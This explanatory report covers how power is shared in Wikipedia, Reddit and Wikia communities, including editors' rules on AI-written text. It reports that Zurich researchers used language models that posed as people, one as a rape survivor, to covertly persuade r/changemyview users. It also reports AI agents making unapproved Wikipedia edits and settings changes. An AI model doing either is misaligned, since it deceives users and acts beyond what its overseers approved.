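Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001, at first had the final say on everything. The editors won their first major concession by leaving. Wales had not ruled out advertising, and on 26 February 2002 an influential editor of the Spanish edition responded by starting a fork, Enciclopedia Libre. Wikipedia's licence allowed him to copy the text, and the community was small enough for him to persuade its core members to join him. A month later the fork had twice as many pages as the Spanish Wikipedia, and after six months about six times as many.

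Wales then promised not to run advertisements and moved Wikipedia from a .com address, which suggests a business, to a .org one. Steinsson writes that most of the Spanish editors soon came back. One 2013 estimate valued the advertising space Wikipedia had given up at as much as $5 billion a year. The fork threatened the Spanish edition and won a concession that covered every language. Steinsson claims that it also put Wikipedia's survival at stake, which is doubtful because editors of the much larger English edition had not left. In 2006 conservative critics founded two rival encyclopedias, Conservapedia and Metapedia, but won no concessions. Most of them were newcomers with little influence over established editors, and Wikipedia was by then too large for their departure to matter.

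Wales gave away more power in 2003, when he could no longer settle every dispute himself. He created the Arbitration Committee and picked its first members. In 2009 he banned a popular administrator of the English edition, and the committee ruled that he had not followed the blocking policy. Wales then gave up his power to block people and his right to ignore committee elections, whose results had been only advisory until then.

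The last confrontation came in 2010, after Fox News reported that Wikipedia hosted pornographic images, including alleged child pornography. Many of the images were on Wikimedia Commons, a library of pictures and other media that all the editions share. Wales feared for the project's reputation and began deleting images while volunteers were still discussing what to do. In a vote, about 75 per cent of participants wanted to remove his powers, and several prominent editors threatened to leave. He gave up nearly all his remaining special powers.

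Wales may have been right that some of the images had to be removed, but the volunteers objected that he had decided alone. They could punish him in ways that LambdaMOO's players could never punish Pavel Curtis, because Wales did not personally own the servers and he needed the editors' work.

Steinsson concludes that these revolts made Wikipedia "wholly responsive to its users", but the revolts removed only the founder's personal powers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which Wales had set up in 2003, kept control of the servers, the software and the money. Volunteers vote on about half the seats on its board, but the Foundation has no members with a legal right to elect or dismiss the people who run it.

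### When the Foundation overrules the editors

In 2014 the Foundation introduced Media Viewer, which enlarges pictures over the article when readers click on them. Editors of the German edition voted by more than two to one to keep it off unless a reader turned it on. An administrator carried out the decision by changing a page of code that runs for every visitor. In August the Foundation reversed the change and locked the page with a new power, "superprotect", which stopped even administrators from editing it.

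Almost 1,000 people signed an open letter against the lock. The Foundation removed it from the German page within weeks and abolished superprotect in November 2015, though Media Viewer remained. The Foundation had a reasonable argument that readers, who vastly outnumber editors, had no say in the German vote, but it responded by building a lock that only its staff could open rather than by asking readers what they wanted.

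The 2019 dispute was about who should punish misconduct. In June the Foundation banned Fram, an administrator of the English edition, from editing it for a year. Its staff kept the complaints confidential, partly to protect the people who made them, and allowed no appeal. When another administrator lifted the ban, the Foundation restored it and temporarily removed that person's powers. More than 20 administrators resigned.

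The Foundation's board then supported a review by the Arbitration Committee, whose members received an edited version of the evidence. In September the committee decided that the evidence did not justify the ban and lifted it, but also removed Fram's administrator powers. Fram could not see the full evidence at either stage. Elected volunteers got the decision back, but nobody had resolved how to give an accused person a fair hearing while protecting those who complain.

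The argument for letting the owner intervene is stronger in some cases. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven people in mainland China from all its projects, and 12 others lost administrator or similar powers on the Chinese edition, including four of its ten most active administrators. In 2022 the Foundation banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, seven of them administrators of the Arabic edition, over what it considered propaganda by people with conflicts of interest. A community can't easily discipline people who hold much of the local power, and volunteers are poorly equipped to investigate a government or protect one another from it. But the reasons for secrecy are also strongest in such cases, so outsiders have little evidence to judge whether the Foundation acted fairly.

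Courts can also overrule editors through the Wikimedia Foundation. In October 2024, the Foundation suspended an entire article because of a court case in India, the only country that has made it do so.

Volunteers tried to gain a formal share of the Foundation's authority through the Movement Charter, which would have created a representative Global Council. The charter needed approval from individual contributors, Wikimedia's affiliated organisations and the Foundation's board. In the vote that ended on 9 July 2024, individuals approved it by 1,710 to 623, or 73 per cent, leaving out neutral votes. Affiliates approved it by 93 to 18, or 84 per cent. The charter failed because the board had voted against it on 8 July.

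The board objected that the council's purpose and costs were unclear, and offered smaller experiments in sharing decisions. It broke no promise, because everyone knew its approval was necessary, but it was judging a proposal to limit its own power. Turnout was also low. About 2,400 individuals cast valid votes, less than 1% of the 277,000 people who volunteered for Wikimedia projects that year.

Relations between editors and the Foundation were still tense in 2026. On 20 May the Foundation announced that it had disbanded Community Tech, a team of five engineers and a manager who built tools that editors had asked for. Some editors suspected the Foundation of retaliating against staff who were trying to form a union. More than 800 editors pledged to stop work if the union called a strike, and Wales tried to reassure them without much success. Editors cannot vote to rehire the engineers, but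 they have some leverage because the Foundation would struggle to replace volunteers who stopped removing vandalism.

### What editors decided about AI

The Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries on 2 June 2025. Readers of the mobile site who opted in would see simplified summaries at the top of some articles. Aya, an open-weight model from Cohere, generated the text. *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* reported that editors at a 2024 Wikimedia conference had thought summaries could help people learn, but those editors may not have represented the rest of the community.

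Other editors were furious. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Tries to Calm Fury Over New AI-Generated Summaries Proposal* quoted one who called the proposal "a truly ghastly idea" and expected the Foundation to go ahead whatever the community thought. Another warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and Wikipedia's reputation, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. The Foundation paused the trial within ten days.

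Editors had no formal power to stop the trial, and the Foundation remained interested in using generative AI. The editors had good reasons to fear errors, but they got the trial paused before it could show whether the summaries contained many mistakes or helped readers understand the articles better.

Editors have much firmer control over what contributors may do with AI. In 2023 they rejected a ban as too harsh, but they tightened the rules as machine-written submissions increased. In August 2025 the English edition began allowing quick deletion of articles that were clearly unreviewed AI text, without the usual week or so of discussion. On 24 November it adopted a short guideline against using language models to "generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline didn't cover using a model to rewrite an existing article, which left a large gap.

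Editors closed that gap on 20 March 2026, when they banned generating or rewriting article content with language models. Lebleu, the volunteer who proposed the rule, worried about AI agents as well as people who paste in text from a chatbot. Earlier that month, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Lebleu told Adair, for *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that administrators were also receiving more and more complaints about AI.

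Quartz reported a result of 40 to 2, though other reports counted 44 supporters. By either count, about 0.03 per cent of the edition's active accounts took part, slightly less than the turnout in Facebook's vote of June 2012. A small turnout matters less on Wikipedia because the decision is easier to revisit. An editor who missed the discussion can propose a change the next month and cite new evidence, whereas Facebook's users had to wait for the company to propose something.

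Editors kept adjusting the text after they adopted it. On 23 March Adair quoted an exception that let people use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. Four days later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower version that allowed only "basic copyedits". By October the rules also covered images and comments, according to *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026), an article on Diff, the Wikimedia community's blog.

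Other editions made their own decisions. The French edition "strongly advised against" generative AI in May 2025 and banned it for writing articles in September 2026. KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles* reported that 92 per cent of the 113 participants in the final poll supported the ban. UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI* describes a similar rule. Russian-speaking editors were wary of AI text in a 2025 survey, but their guidance does not go as far as banning it.

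| Edition | Main rule by October 2026 | What editors may still do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | No generating or rewriting articles | Copyedit their own text; translate, then check the result |
| French | No writing articles, and no generative AI in discussions between editors | If experienced, correct the form of a text or summarise a source they have read |
| Ukrainian | No writing or rewriting whole articles | Proofread; translate between languages they know well; look for sources |
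| Russian | Caution, with no ban | Use AI text if they check it by hand and disclose it |

None of these communities rejected AI altogether. Diff's *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026) describes volunteers who use language models to write software that checks article quality or replaces deprecated links to archive.today, a web archive. Some veteran editors have worried since 2023 that Wikipedia is starting to resist change by reflex. But David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the English rule was not strict enough.

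Bans on AI-written text are hard to enforce. One volunteer's program looks for edit summaries that seem machine-written, and about 55 per cent of its flags are false alarms. Its results suggest that new editors attempt about two AI-written edits an hour on the English edition. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models requires more evidence than a suspicious style before anyone punishes an editor, because some people write like a chatbot.

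Lebleu has also worked with Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text. The software flagged about 20 per cent of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 or 16 per cent in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. Lebleu cautioned that text from newer models may just be harder to detect. The March ban also came too late to explain a fall over the first months of the year, although the November guideline might have contributed.

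The Foundation has helped enforce the editors' decision by building Paste Check, which warns people when they paste text that carries traces of a major chatbot. The tool became standard on the English edition in September 2026 and on the others in October. In 2014, by contrast, the Foundation had written code to defeat a rule that volunteers had made.

The rules have even affected what some models do outside Wikipedia. According to IBTimes UK, Lebleu told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that Claude had sometimes refused to write a Wikipedia article because this would break Wikipedia's policies. It isn't clear whether Anthropic trained Claude to do this or Claude picked up the policies from text about Wikipedia. Anthropic has not given Wikipedia's editors authority over Claude, and people can modify an open-weight model so that it writes such articles.

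Some AI agents have ignored Wikimedia's procedures. The Foundation reported on Diff in 2026 that agents it believed OpenAI operated had made unapproved test edits and changed the settings of a citation tool. The agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia data service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems. English Wikipedia has required human approval and supervision for bots since 2002, but this requirement doesn't stop operators who run bots without seeking approval.

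### What a public record and a shared purpose contribute

Every Wikipedia page has a history that lists each past version, with the time of the edit and the account or address that made it. Anyone can compare two versions or restore an old one. This makes it fairly safe to let strangers edit, because undoing a bad change usually takes less effort than making it. The history also improves arguments about conduct, because when one editor accuses another of deleting sources, both editors and an arbitrator can link to the exact edit. By contrast, in the SamIAm case at LambdaMOO, the arbitrator never published the charges, by Stivale's account.

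A shared purpose gives editors a standard for judging those arguments. They can disagree about the mayor and still agree that an encyclopedia needs reliable sources, so a closer can set aside twelve comments that offer none. Facebook's users had no comparable goal, so a closer there would have had no agreed basis for choosing between their ideas of privacy. Consensus also works less well on Wikipedia when people disagree about the purpose itself. Editors and the Foundation disagreed over Media Viewer partly because one side was thinking of the people who write articles and the other of the people who read them.

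Generative AI weakens the protection that the edit history provides. An editor can still remove a machine-written article with a click, but first someone has to find out whether it is wrong. According to Lebleu, invented references have become rarer, but real references that do not support the text are very common. A volunteer may have to open every source to check an article that a chatbot can produce in seconds.

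## How much power do Reddit's volunteer moderators have against the company?

Reddit's volunteer moderators run their own forums with little interference, much as Wikipedia's editors run the encyclopedia, but the site belongs to a listed company with revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025. Moderators' strongest way to pressure the company has been the blackout, in which they close their forums to the public. They won concessions this way in 2015 and 2021. A much larger blackout in 2023 did not stop Reddit from charging for access to its data, and moderators now need the company's permission to close most forums.

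### Two layers of rules

Reddit consists of more than 100,000 forums on particular topics, called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". The company writes rules for the whole site, including bans on harassment and threats of violence, and each subreddit's moderators add their own rules for that subreddit. *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, a company post from late 2025, describes this as letting communities "make their own rules (on top of ours)". On r/changemyview, for example, people who post an opinion for others to argue against must start replying within three hours.

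Moderators can remove posts and comments, ban people, set up automatic filters and decide who may post. *To Act or React* (2019) explains that their authority covers only their own subreddit, so a person banned from one can still use the others. Only the company's employees can ban someone from the whole site. Reddit calls them "admins", but Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers.

The company can also quarantine or ban a whole subreddit. According to *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), a quarantine hides the subreddit from Reddit's search results and front page and shows visitors a warning, while a ban makes it inaccessible and removes all its earlier posts. Reddit first banned subreddits for harassment in 2015, when it closed five.

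### Getting the job and losing it

Users have been able to create subreddits since January 2008. A subreddit's founder becomes its first moderator and can appoint others. Moderators rank by seniority and can remove only those junior to them. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016), a study based partly on interviews with 14 moderators, reports that the only other people who can remove a moderator are Reddit's employees.

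Some subreddits choose new moderators carefully. One popular forum received 600 applications in a single round and interviewed 60 people. Others held elections, but had to build their own ballots because Reddit's software had none. Moderators often screened the candidates first. A moderator of a forum for a minority group told Matias that screening was necessary because bigots might otherwise win. An elected moderator still depends on senior moderators to respect the result, since the software lets them remove anyone below them.

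Members who dislike a moderator's decision can write to the moderators' shared inbox, argue in public, or leave and start another subreddit, which begins without the old one's members or obvious name. Members can also ask Reddit to replace a moderator who has become inactive.

On 17 November 2026, Reddit replaced the founder of the subreddit for Emeryville, a small city in California, as its moderator, six days after a user asked it to. He had been the only moderator since 2011, and members complained that he ignored messages about a local blogger who kept posting links to his own site. The founder called it a "hostile takeover" and appealed without success, according to The E'ville Eye's *Emeryville Reddit Moderator Ousted After Growing Complaints of Inaction*. The E'ville Eye covers the same city as the blogger, so it isn't a neutral source.

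The new moderator, whom Reddit's staff had chosen, banned links to content by anyone under a permanent restraining order protecting city employees, which in practice meant the blogger. Once the rule was in place, he polled members, who supported it by 37 votes to 13. Fewer than 2 per cent of the subreddit's roughly 2,800 weekly visitors took part.

### What the unpaid work is worth

Reddit doesn't pay its moderators, and it bans them from taking payment from anyone else for moderating. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates what the company saves, using private logs of what moderators did in 126 subreddits. Of these, 84 came from a program that publishes moderators' logs, 36 from invitations to 400 randomly chosen subreddits, and six through the moderators of those 36.

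The logs covered more than 800,000 actions by over 900 moderators, but recorded only when each action ended. The researchers therefore estimated how long an action took by measuring the time since the same moderator's previous action. If that was more than 60 seconds, they assumed the moderator had taken a break and used that moderator's typical time for the same kind of action instead.

To extend the result to the whole site, the researchers looked for public signs of how much work a moderator did. The best was the number of comments the person had posted with an official moderator's badge. Using this and other public data, they estimated that the 21,522 moderators they counted as active in 2020 worked a total of 466 hours a day, or about 170,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, the median rate American content moderators asked for on the freelance site Upwork, the work was worth $3.4 million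 a year, or 2.8 per cent of Reddit's revenue in 2019. At the median Philippine rate of $6, it was worth $1 million.

The estimate is a minimum because the logs leave out time spent answering messages, discussing difficult cases and writing moderation software, and the researchers could not include private subreddits. The total averages only 78 seconds a day for each active moderator, but the busiest tenth of moderators in the sample did 68 per cent of the work. Pringle (2026) reports in *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year* that some subreddits advertise for volunteers who can give about three hours a day.

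Li and colleagues hoped that moderators would use the figure to bargain for better tools and more say in the site's policies. But a low figure could weaken their position. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 1.5 per cent of Reddit's revenue in 2025, which the company could afford. It could not easily buy moderators' knowledge of thousands of separate communities, however. Moderators' ability to close forums that carried its advertising is what frightened the company in 2015.

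Many moderators say they do not want wages. One told Matias in 2015, "I don't think I work for reddit". Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Pringle in 2026 that moderators would probably refuse pay because they value their independence. Wong has an interest in believing this, but Matias heard similar views from moderators.

### Three blackouts

The three largest revolts differed most in what they asked the company to give up:

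| | July 2015 | March 2021 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Dismissal of Victoria Taylor, an employee who helped moderators | Hiring of Aimee Knight, and removal of posts about her | Charges for access to Reddit's data |
| Demand | Better tools and communication | End her employment and stop the removals | Cheaper access for outside apps |
| Scale | 2,278 subreddits | 47 subreddits with over a million subscribers each, and many smaller ones | Almost 7,000 subreddits |
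| Duration | Less than a day for most | A day or two | Planned for 48 hours; some continued for weeks |
| Result | Reddit promised improvements | Knight left the company | Charges went ahead, with some exemptions |

Taylor organised live question-and-answer sessions with well-known people on r/IAmA. Reddit dismissed her on 2 July 2015 without warning the moderators, who were in the middle of a session. They closed the subreddit while they decided what to do, and moderators of other subreddits then closed theirs. Many had been asking for better software for years and saw the dismissal as more evidence that the company ignored them. Most of the closed subreddits reopened the next afternoon, according to The Society Pages, though some stayed closed all weekend.

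Reddit gave in within hours and promised to put more resources into moderators' needs. Within two months it had hired its first chief technology officer, partly to improve the moderation software. The chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week after the blackout, but the moderators were only one source of pressure on her. Other users were already attacking her over the harassment bans, and a petition against her had almost 200,000 signatures. Despite the promise of better tools, many moderators in 2023 still relied on outside apps for functions that Reddit's own app lacked.

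Matias also studied why some subreddits joined and others did not. In *Going Dark* (2016) he compared the 2,278 subreddits that closed, about 4 per cent of the 52,735 active ones, with the rest. He suggested explanations in public threads, let Reddit users criticise them, and then tested them statistically. According to his summary for the Social Media Collective (2016), subreddits were more likely to join if they had more moderators, if moderating them involved more work or risk, or if their moderators took part in forums about Reddit itself. They were less likely to join if they had few links to other subreddits or if their moderators spent more time taking part in their own subreddit.

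These are correlations, but they suggest that a blackout depends on moderators knowing one another, and that the moderators closest to their members were the most reluctant to shut them out. Some moderators asked members to vote first. In one group of allied subreddits, a vote favoured closing, but the senior moderators dismissed it as the work of a "rogue faction" and kept every subreddit open. Elsewhere, members expelled or criticised moderators who had joined the blackout without asking them. Moderators often defended themselves by pointing to a vote, but few members had noticed it because it was held at such short notice.

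The 2021 protest was shorter and had a simpler aim. Reddit had hired Knight, a former British politician. Two parties had suspended her, the first after she employed her father as her election agent while he faced charges of child sexual abuse. Reddit then suspended a moderator of r/ukpolitics for posting a news article that mentioned her. Moderators closed their subreddits over the hiring and what they saw as censorship. On 24 March Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, announced that she no longer worked for the company. He admitted that Reddit had not vetted her properly and said its measures to protect her from harassment had gone too far.

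### The 2023 dispute over data

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, the interface that outside software uses to read the site and post to it. Access had been free since 2008. AI developers had used the API to collect conversations as training data, and Huffman said Reddit should not give the value of that data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

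The same prices applied to apps that people used to read Reddit on their phones. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) puts the price at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, one of the most popular apps, had about 900,000 daily users. Its developer, Christian Selig, calculated that he would have to pay $20 million a year, and he closed the app on 30 June. Others closed too, while a few survived by charging for subscriptions.

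Moderators had practical reasons to object. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that many used these apps because they included moderation tools missing from Reddit's own app. The moderators of r/Blind said they could no longer moderate on a phone without these apps. Reddit responded by exempting moderation tools and non-commercial apps for disabled people. This helped some moderators, but those who used Apollo still lost it because it was a commercial reading app as well as a moderation tool.

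Reddit had a stronger case for charging AI developers than for charging the apps. A company that trains a model on Reddit's conversations may never send a reader back, whereas Apollo's users were reading and writing on Reddit every day. Reddit replied that the apps also cost it money to support, and that the price was close to its own costs. It could still have charged the apps differently from AI developers, as it did with moderation tools. Fortune (2023) reported that Huffman's session answering users' questions about the plan seemed only to make the backlash worse.

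On 12 June moderators closed almost 7,000 subreddits, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science. That number comes from *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which reports on an experiment that was running on Reddit at the time. Most of the moderators had announced that they would reopen after 48 hours, so the company had good reason to wait. Huffman told staff in a memo that the protest would pass.

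When some subreddits stayed closed, Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, attacked the moderators' right to make that decision. He told NBC News that they resembled a "landed gentry" because the first to arrive kept their positions and chose their successors. He called this undemocratic and said members should be able to vote moderators out.

Huffman was right that members had no vote on who moderated them, and many moderators had closed subreddits that millions of people used. But rather than holding elections, Reddit warned moderators that it could replace them, and it replaced some who refused to reopen large subreddits. Huffman answered to shareholders, and Reddit's members could not vote him out either.

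The threat was effective. The moderators of r/Art reopened their forum but allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Others labelled their forums as adult content, which kept advertisements off them, until the company stepped in. On 21 July it took over r/malefashionadvice, where people had been urging members to move to other sites. Replacing moderators also meant losing their expertise. A former moderator of r/AccidentalRenaissance, which collects photographs that look like Renaissance paintings, said that several of the original moderators had studied art history, and that after Reddit removed them the pictures were no longer Renaissance at all.

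The largest blackout thus achieved the least. Steinsson compares closing forums to a strike, and argues that users lose power as a platform grows because they have fewer places to go. Reddit had gained when users left a rival, Digg, but in 2023 Reddit's users had no site of similar size to move to. That fits the result, though the demands also differed. Parting with one employee in 2021 was a small concession for Reddit. In 2023 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and giving way would have meant changing how it planned to make money from its data. Moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also went on strike that year, over a policy that stopped them from removing AI-generated answers. Their demand was narrower, and they won it through negotiation.

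### Fewer ways to protest

In September 2024 Reddit changed the setting that had made blackouts possible. Moderators now had to ask Reddit's permission before making a public subreddit private or labelling it as adult content. The company automatically approved requests from very small or new subreddits, and moderators could still restrict posting for up to seven days without asking. Reddit said people had used the old setting to break the site, but it promised to listen to protests.

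A year later Reddit barred anyone from moderating more than five subreddits that each have over 100,000 weekly visitors. The company estimated that this would affect 0.1 per cent of active moderators, some of whom objected strongly (Harding, 2025, *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*). Reddit began enforcing the limit in March 2026 and offered advisory roles to some of the moderators who had to step down, according to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*.

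The company's reason was that "distinct communities require distinct leaders". The limit answers part of Huffman's complaint about people who hold power for too long, although someone who runs one enormous subreddit can stay. It also makes another blackout harder to organise, whether or not Reddit intended this, because one person can no longer close a dozen of the largest forums. Matias's study suggests that such connections between subreddits helped the 2015 protest spread.

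Moderators have also become more dependent on Reddit's own software. In August 2026 the company gave more of them access to Rules Hub, an AI-powered moderation tool (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). The next month it announced that on 13 November it would end its RSS feeds, which let outside programs follow new posts. It blamed automated data collection by AI companies and told users "There is no replacement" (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*).

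Some moderators had used the feeds to alert them to trouble in their forums. Reddit advised them to switch to an app that sends alerts to the chat service Discord, according to Clubic's *Reddit ferme le robinet du RSS*. Public access to the API is due to end by March 2027. Developers of approved apps and bots must register them by 12 January or lose access, but Reddit has not said what will happen to registered apps after March.

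The company still sells the conversations that moderators look after. Business Today's *Reddit plans to restrict access for logged out users* notes that it licenses data to OpenAI and Google. Its revenue from sources other than advertising reached $43 million in the second quarter of 2026, though not all of that comes from AI licences. Moderators have no vote on these contracts and no share of the money.

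Wong told Pringle that relations with moderators had "greatly improved". No blackout since 2023 has matched the scale of that year's, but moderators have also lost the easiest way to start one. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements between moderators, cites recent research in which moderators reported high expectations, little support from the platform and burnout.

### The AI experiment on r/changemyview

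In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview had to defend their rules against outsiders. Members of the subreddit award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, which made it an attractive place to test how persuasive AI could be. The subreddit's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary people.

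Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers also had a model guess the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts and tailor the argument accordingly. They told the moderators only after collecting the data. They said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that telling people in advance would have ruined the experiment.

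The researchers claimed in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. This is weak evidence of how persuasive the models were, because the draft never went through peer review and the AI comments could include life stories made up to suit each argument, while most human commenters presumably argued as themselves.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that blocking publication would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told their members what had happened and published the names of the accounts. Reddit, which had sitewide powers the moderators lacked, banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Within days the researchers agreed not to publish.

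## Do volunteer-run communities end up ruled by a few?

Many do. Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's administrators make up a tiny share of the people who use those sites, and they can hold their positions for years. Whether this harms a community depends on how they got the job, whether anyone can replace them and what they do with their powers.

People who complain about a ruling clique can mean three different things. Participation is unequal when a few members do most of the work. Membership is unrepresentative when those who take part differ from the public they serve, for example because few are women. Leaders abuse their power when they use it against members for their own ends, such as by blocking critics. Unequal participation and abuse can each occur without the other. For example, one fair-minded enthusiast can maintain a wiki almost alone without abusing anyone, and administrators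 who share the work equally can still silence everyone else.

### The iron law of oligarchy

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why democratic political parties became less democratic as they grew. He called the pattern the "iron law of oligarchy" (oligarchy is rule by a few). *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested it on wikis, websites that visitors can edit.

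Shaw and Hill split the iron law of oligarchy into two claims. The first is that as a voluntary organisation grows, a small group of leaders gains a monopoly over its decisions. The second is that those leaders develop interests of their own and steer the organisation away from what its members want. Because the law requires both, a large community that kept admitting new leaders would be evidence against it, as would one whose few leaders kept doing what members wanted.

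The wikis were on Wikia, a company that Jimmy Wales co-founded in 2004, and many covered games, films or television series. They were a demanding test because the software set no limit on the number of administrators and adding one took no resources. Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top 1 per cent and dropped those with damaged records, which left 683. The median wiki in this group had 218 contributors and seven administrators.

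They used weekly records up to April 2010 to see what changed as more people contributed, after allowing for each wiki's age, activity and existing number of administrators. The last column converts their coefficients into the rough effect of having twice as many contributors:

| Prediction | What they measured each week | With twice as many contributors |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership closes | Whether the wiki appointed a new administrator | Odds about 14% lower |
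| Administrators do more of the governing | Their edits to pages about rules and policy | About 2% more |
| Administrators overrule members more | Their reversals of experienced contributors' edits | About 3% more |

All the results are in the direction Michels predicted. On Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, new contributors kept joining until the records end in 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005.

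But the changes in administrators' editing are small. The paper's text describes increases of 3 and 5 per cent for every 1 per cent more contributors, but its table of coefficients implies that increases of that size are associated with about 2.7 times as many contributors. On a typical wiki, these increases amount to a fraction of an edit a week. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that members might not experience this as a stark shift into oligarchy, though they add that a single reversal can discourage an editor.

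An administrator who undoes an experienced member's edit may also be right, so reversals are weak evidence that leaders were using a wiki for their own purposes. The evidence that governing became more concentrated is stronger. Shaw and Hill found that as a wiki's membership grew, fewer people worked on its rules for the same amount of rule-making, even when they ignored who was an administrator.

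Some of the wikis still looked robustly democratic, so Michels's iron law of oligarchy seems to be only a tendency. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. That study covered one policy on one unusually large wiki, whereas Shaw and Hill measured averages across hundreds of wikis.

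### Why Wikipedia's newcomers stopped staying

Early members can also become entrenched without anyone trying to seize power. The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) attribute the decline to how established editors handled the earlier influx of newcomers.

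The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the newcomers had got worse. With some Wikipedia volunteers, they judged a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, looking at each person's first editing session without knowing when it took place. In early 2006 about 80 per cent of newcomers were trying to help, and that share stayed fairly steady afterwards.

Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reversed by other editors in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent. Each of these figures rests on only about 80 people, but the link between rejection and leaving also appears among all 1,708 well-meaning newcomers in the sample. Rejection doesn't explain the whole decline, because later newcomers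 were less likely to stay even when nobody had rejected their work.

Editors had good reasons for becoming stricter. Vandalism had grown with the site, and false claims about living people had caused scandals. Editors built tools such as Huggle, which shows a volunteer one suspicious edit after another and lets them reverse each with a click. But working this fast left little time for discussion. When newcomers went to an article's talk page to discuss a reversal, editors who had used Huggle replied 7 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in 2010 for those who had reversed the edit by hand.

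The rules also became harder to change. In 2005 editors proposed 217 new policies and guidelines and adopted 27. In 2011 they proposed only 16, and by then the success rate had settled at about 7.5 per cent. Edits to existing rules were also increasingly likely to be undone, especially those by newer editors. Later arrivals therefore had to follow rules written by people who had joined early.

This affects who is in the community as well as its size. Halfaker and colleagues cite a finding that women made only 9 per cent of edits, and argue that no one can claim the encyclopedia has reached its natural size while so many potential contributors are still missing.

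Across 740 wikis on Wikia, the average community also grew and then declined, so Wikipedia's size and fame can't be the only cause of its decline. It is less clear whether the English edition has recovered. The 2024 count of active accounts can't be compared with the 56,400 of 2007, because it includes anyone who used an account even once in 30 days. The number of administrators is easier to compare, and it has fallen by almost a fifth since 2006. Researchers were still concerned enough about keeping new editors to study a special start page for them in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023).

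### How a few administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia

A small group did seize control of the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and used it to spread far-right accounts of history from at least 2011 until 2020, as Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) describe in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, where Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime murdered prisoners during the Second World War, called the site a collection and labour camp. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave the victim counts of known deniers the same weight as those of historians.

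The takeover began with appointments. Most of the founding editors had left by 2007, and one of their successors became practically the only active bureaucrat, the role that can appoint and remove administrators. A second leader made friends administrators and gave two allies access to "checkuser", a tool that shows the network addresses behind accounts to help catch people who use several. According to a steward, an elected volunteer with powers across all editions, one of these allies later fabricated checkuser data. The group agreed on its positions privately on Discord and Telegram, then presented them on the site as if everyone agreed. Its members freely blocked critics, including an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias and was blocked under a rule against hate speech.

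Editors complained about this in three public discussions on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the editions deal with shared problems, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight reported that the edition was playing down Ustasha crimes. Getting anyone to act was harder, because each edition chooses its own leaders and very little authority exists above them. Volunteers did most of the work of removing the group. Many of its administrators had lost their positions by 2020, and The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, dates the ringleader's ban from all Wikimedia projects to November 2020.

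The Wikimedia Foundation published its assessment in 2021, after the group had lost control. It found "systemic, deeply-rooted bias and disinformation" and called the episode "project capture". It partly blamed the 2003 decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions for what many linguists treat as one language, because this gathered nationalists together. The assessment, as quoted in The Signpost, also found a "significant weakness" in how the volunteers and the Foundation govern, since discussions on Meta-Wiki had evidently failed and editors had no adequate alternative.

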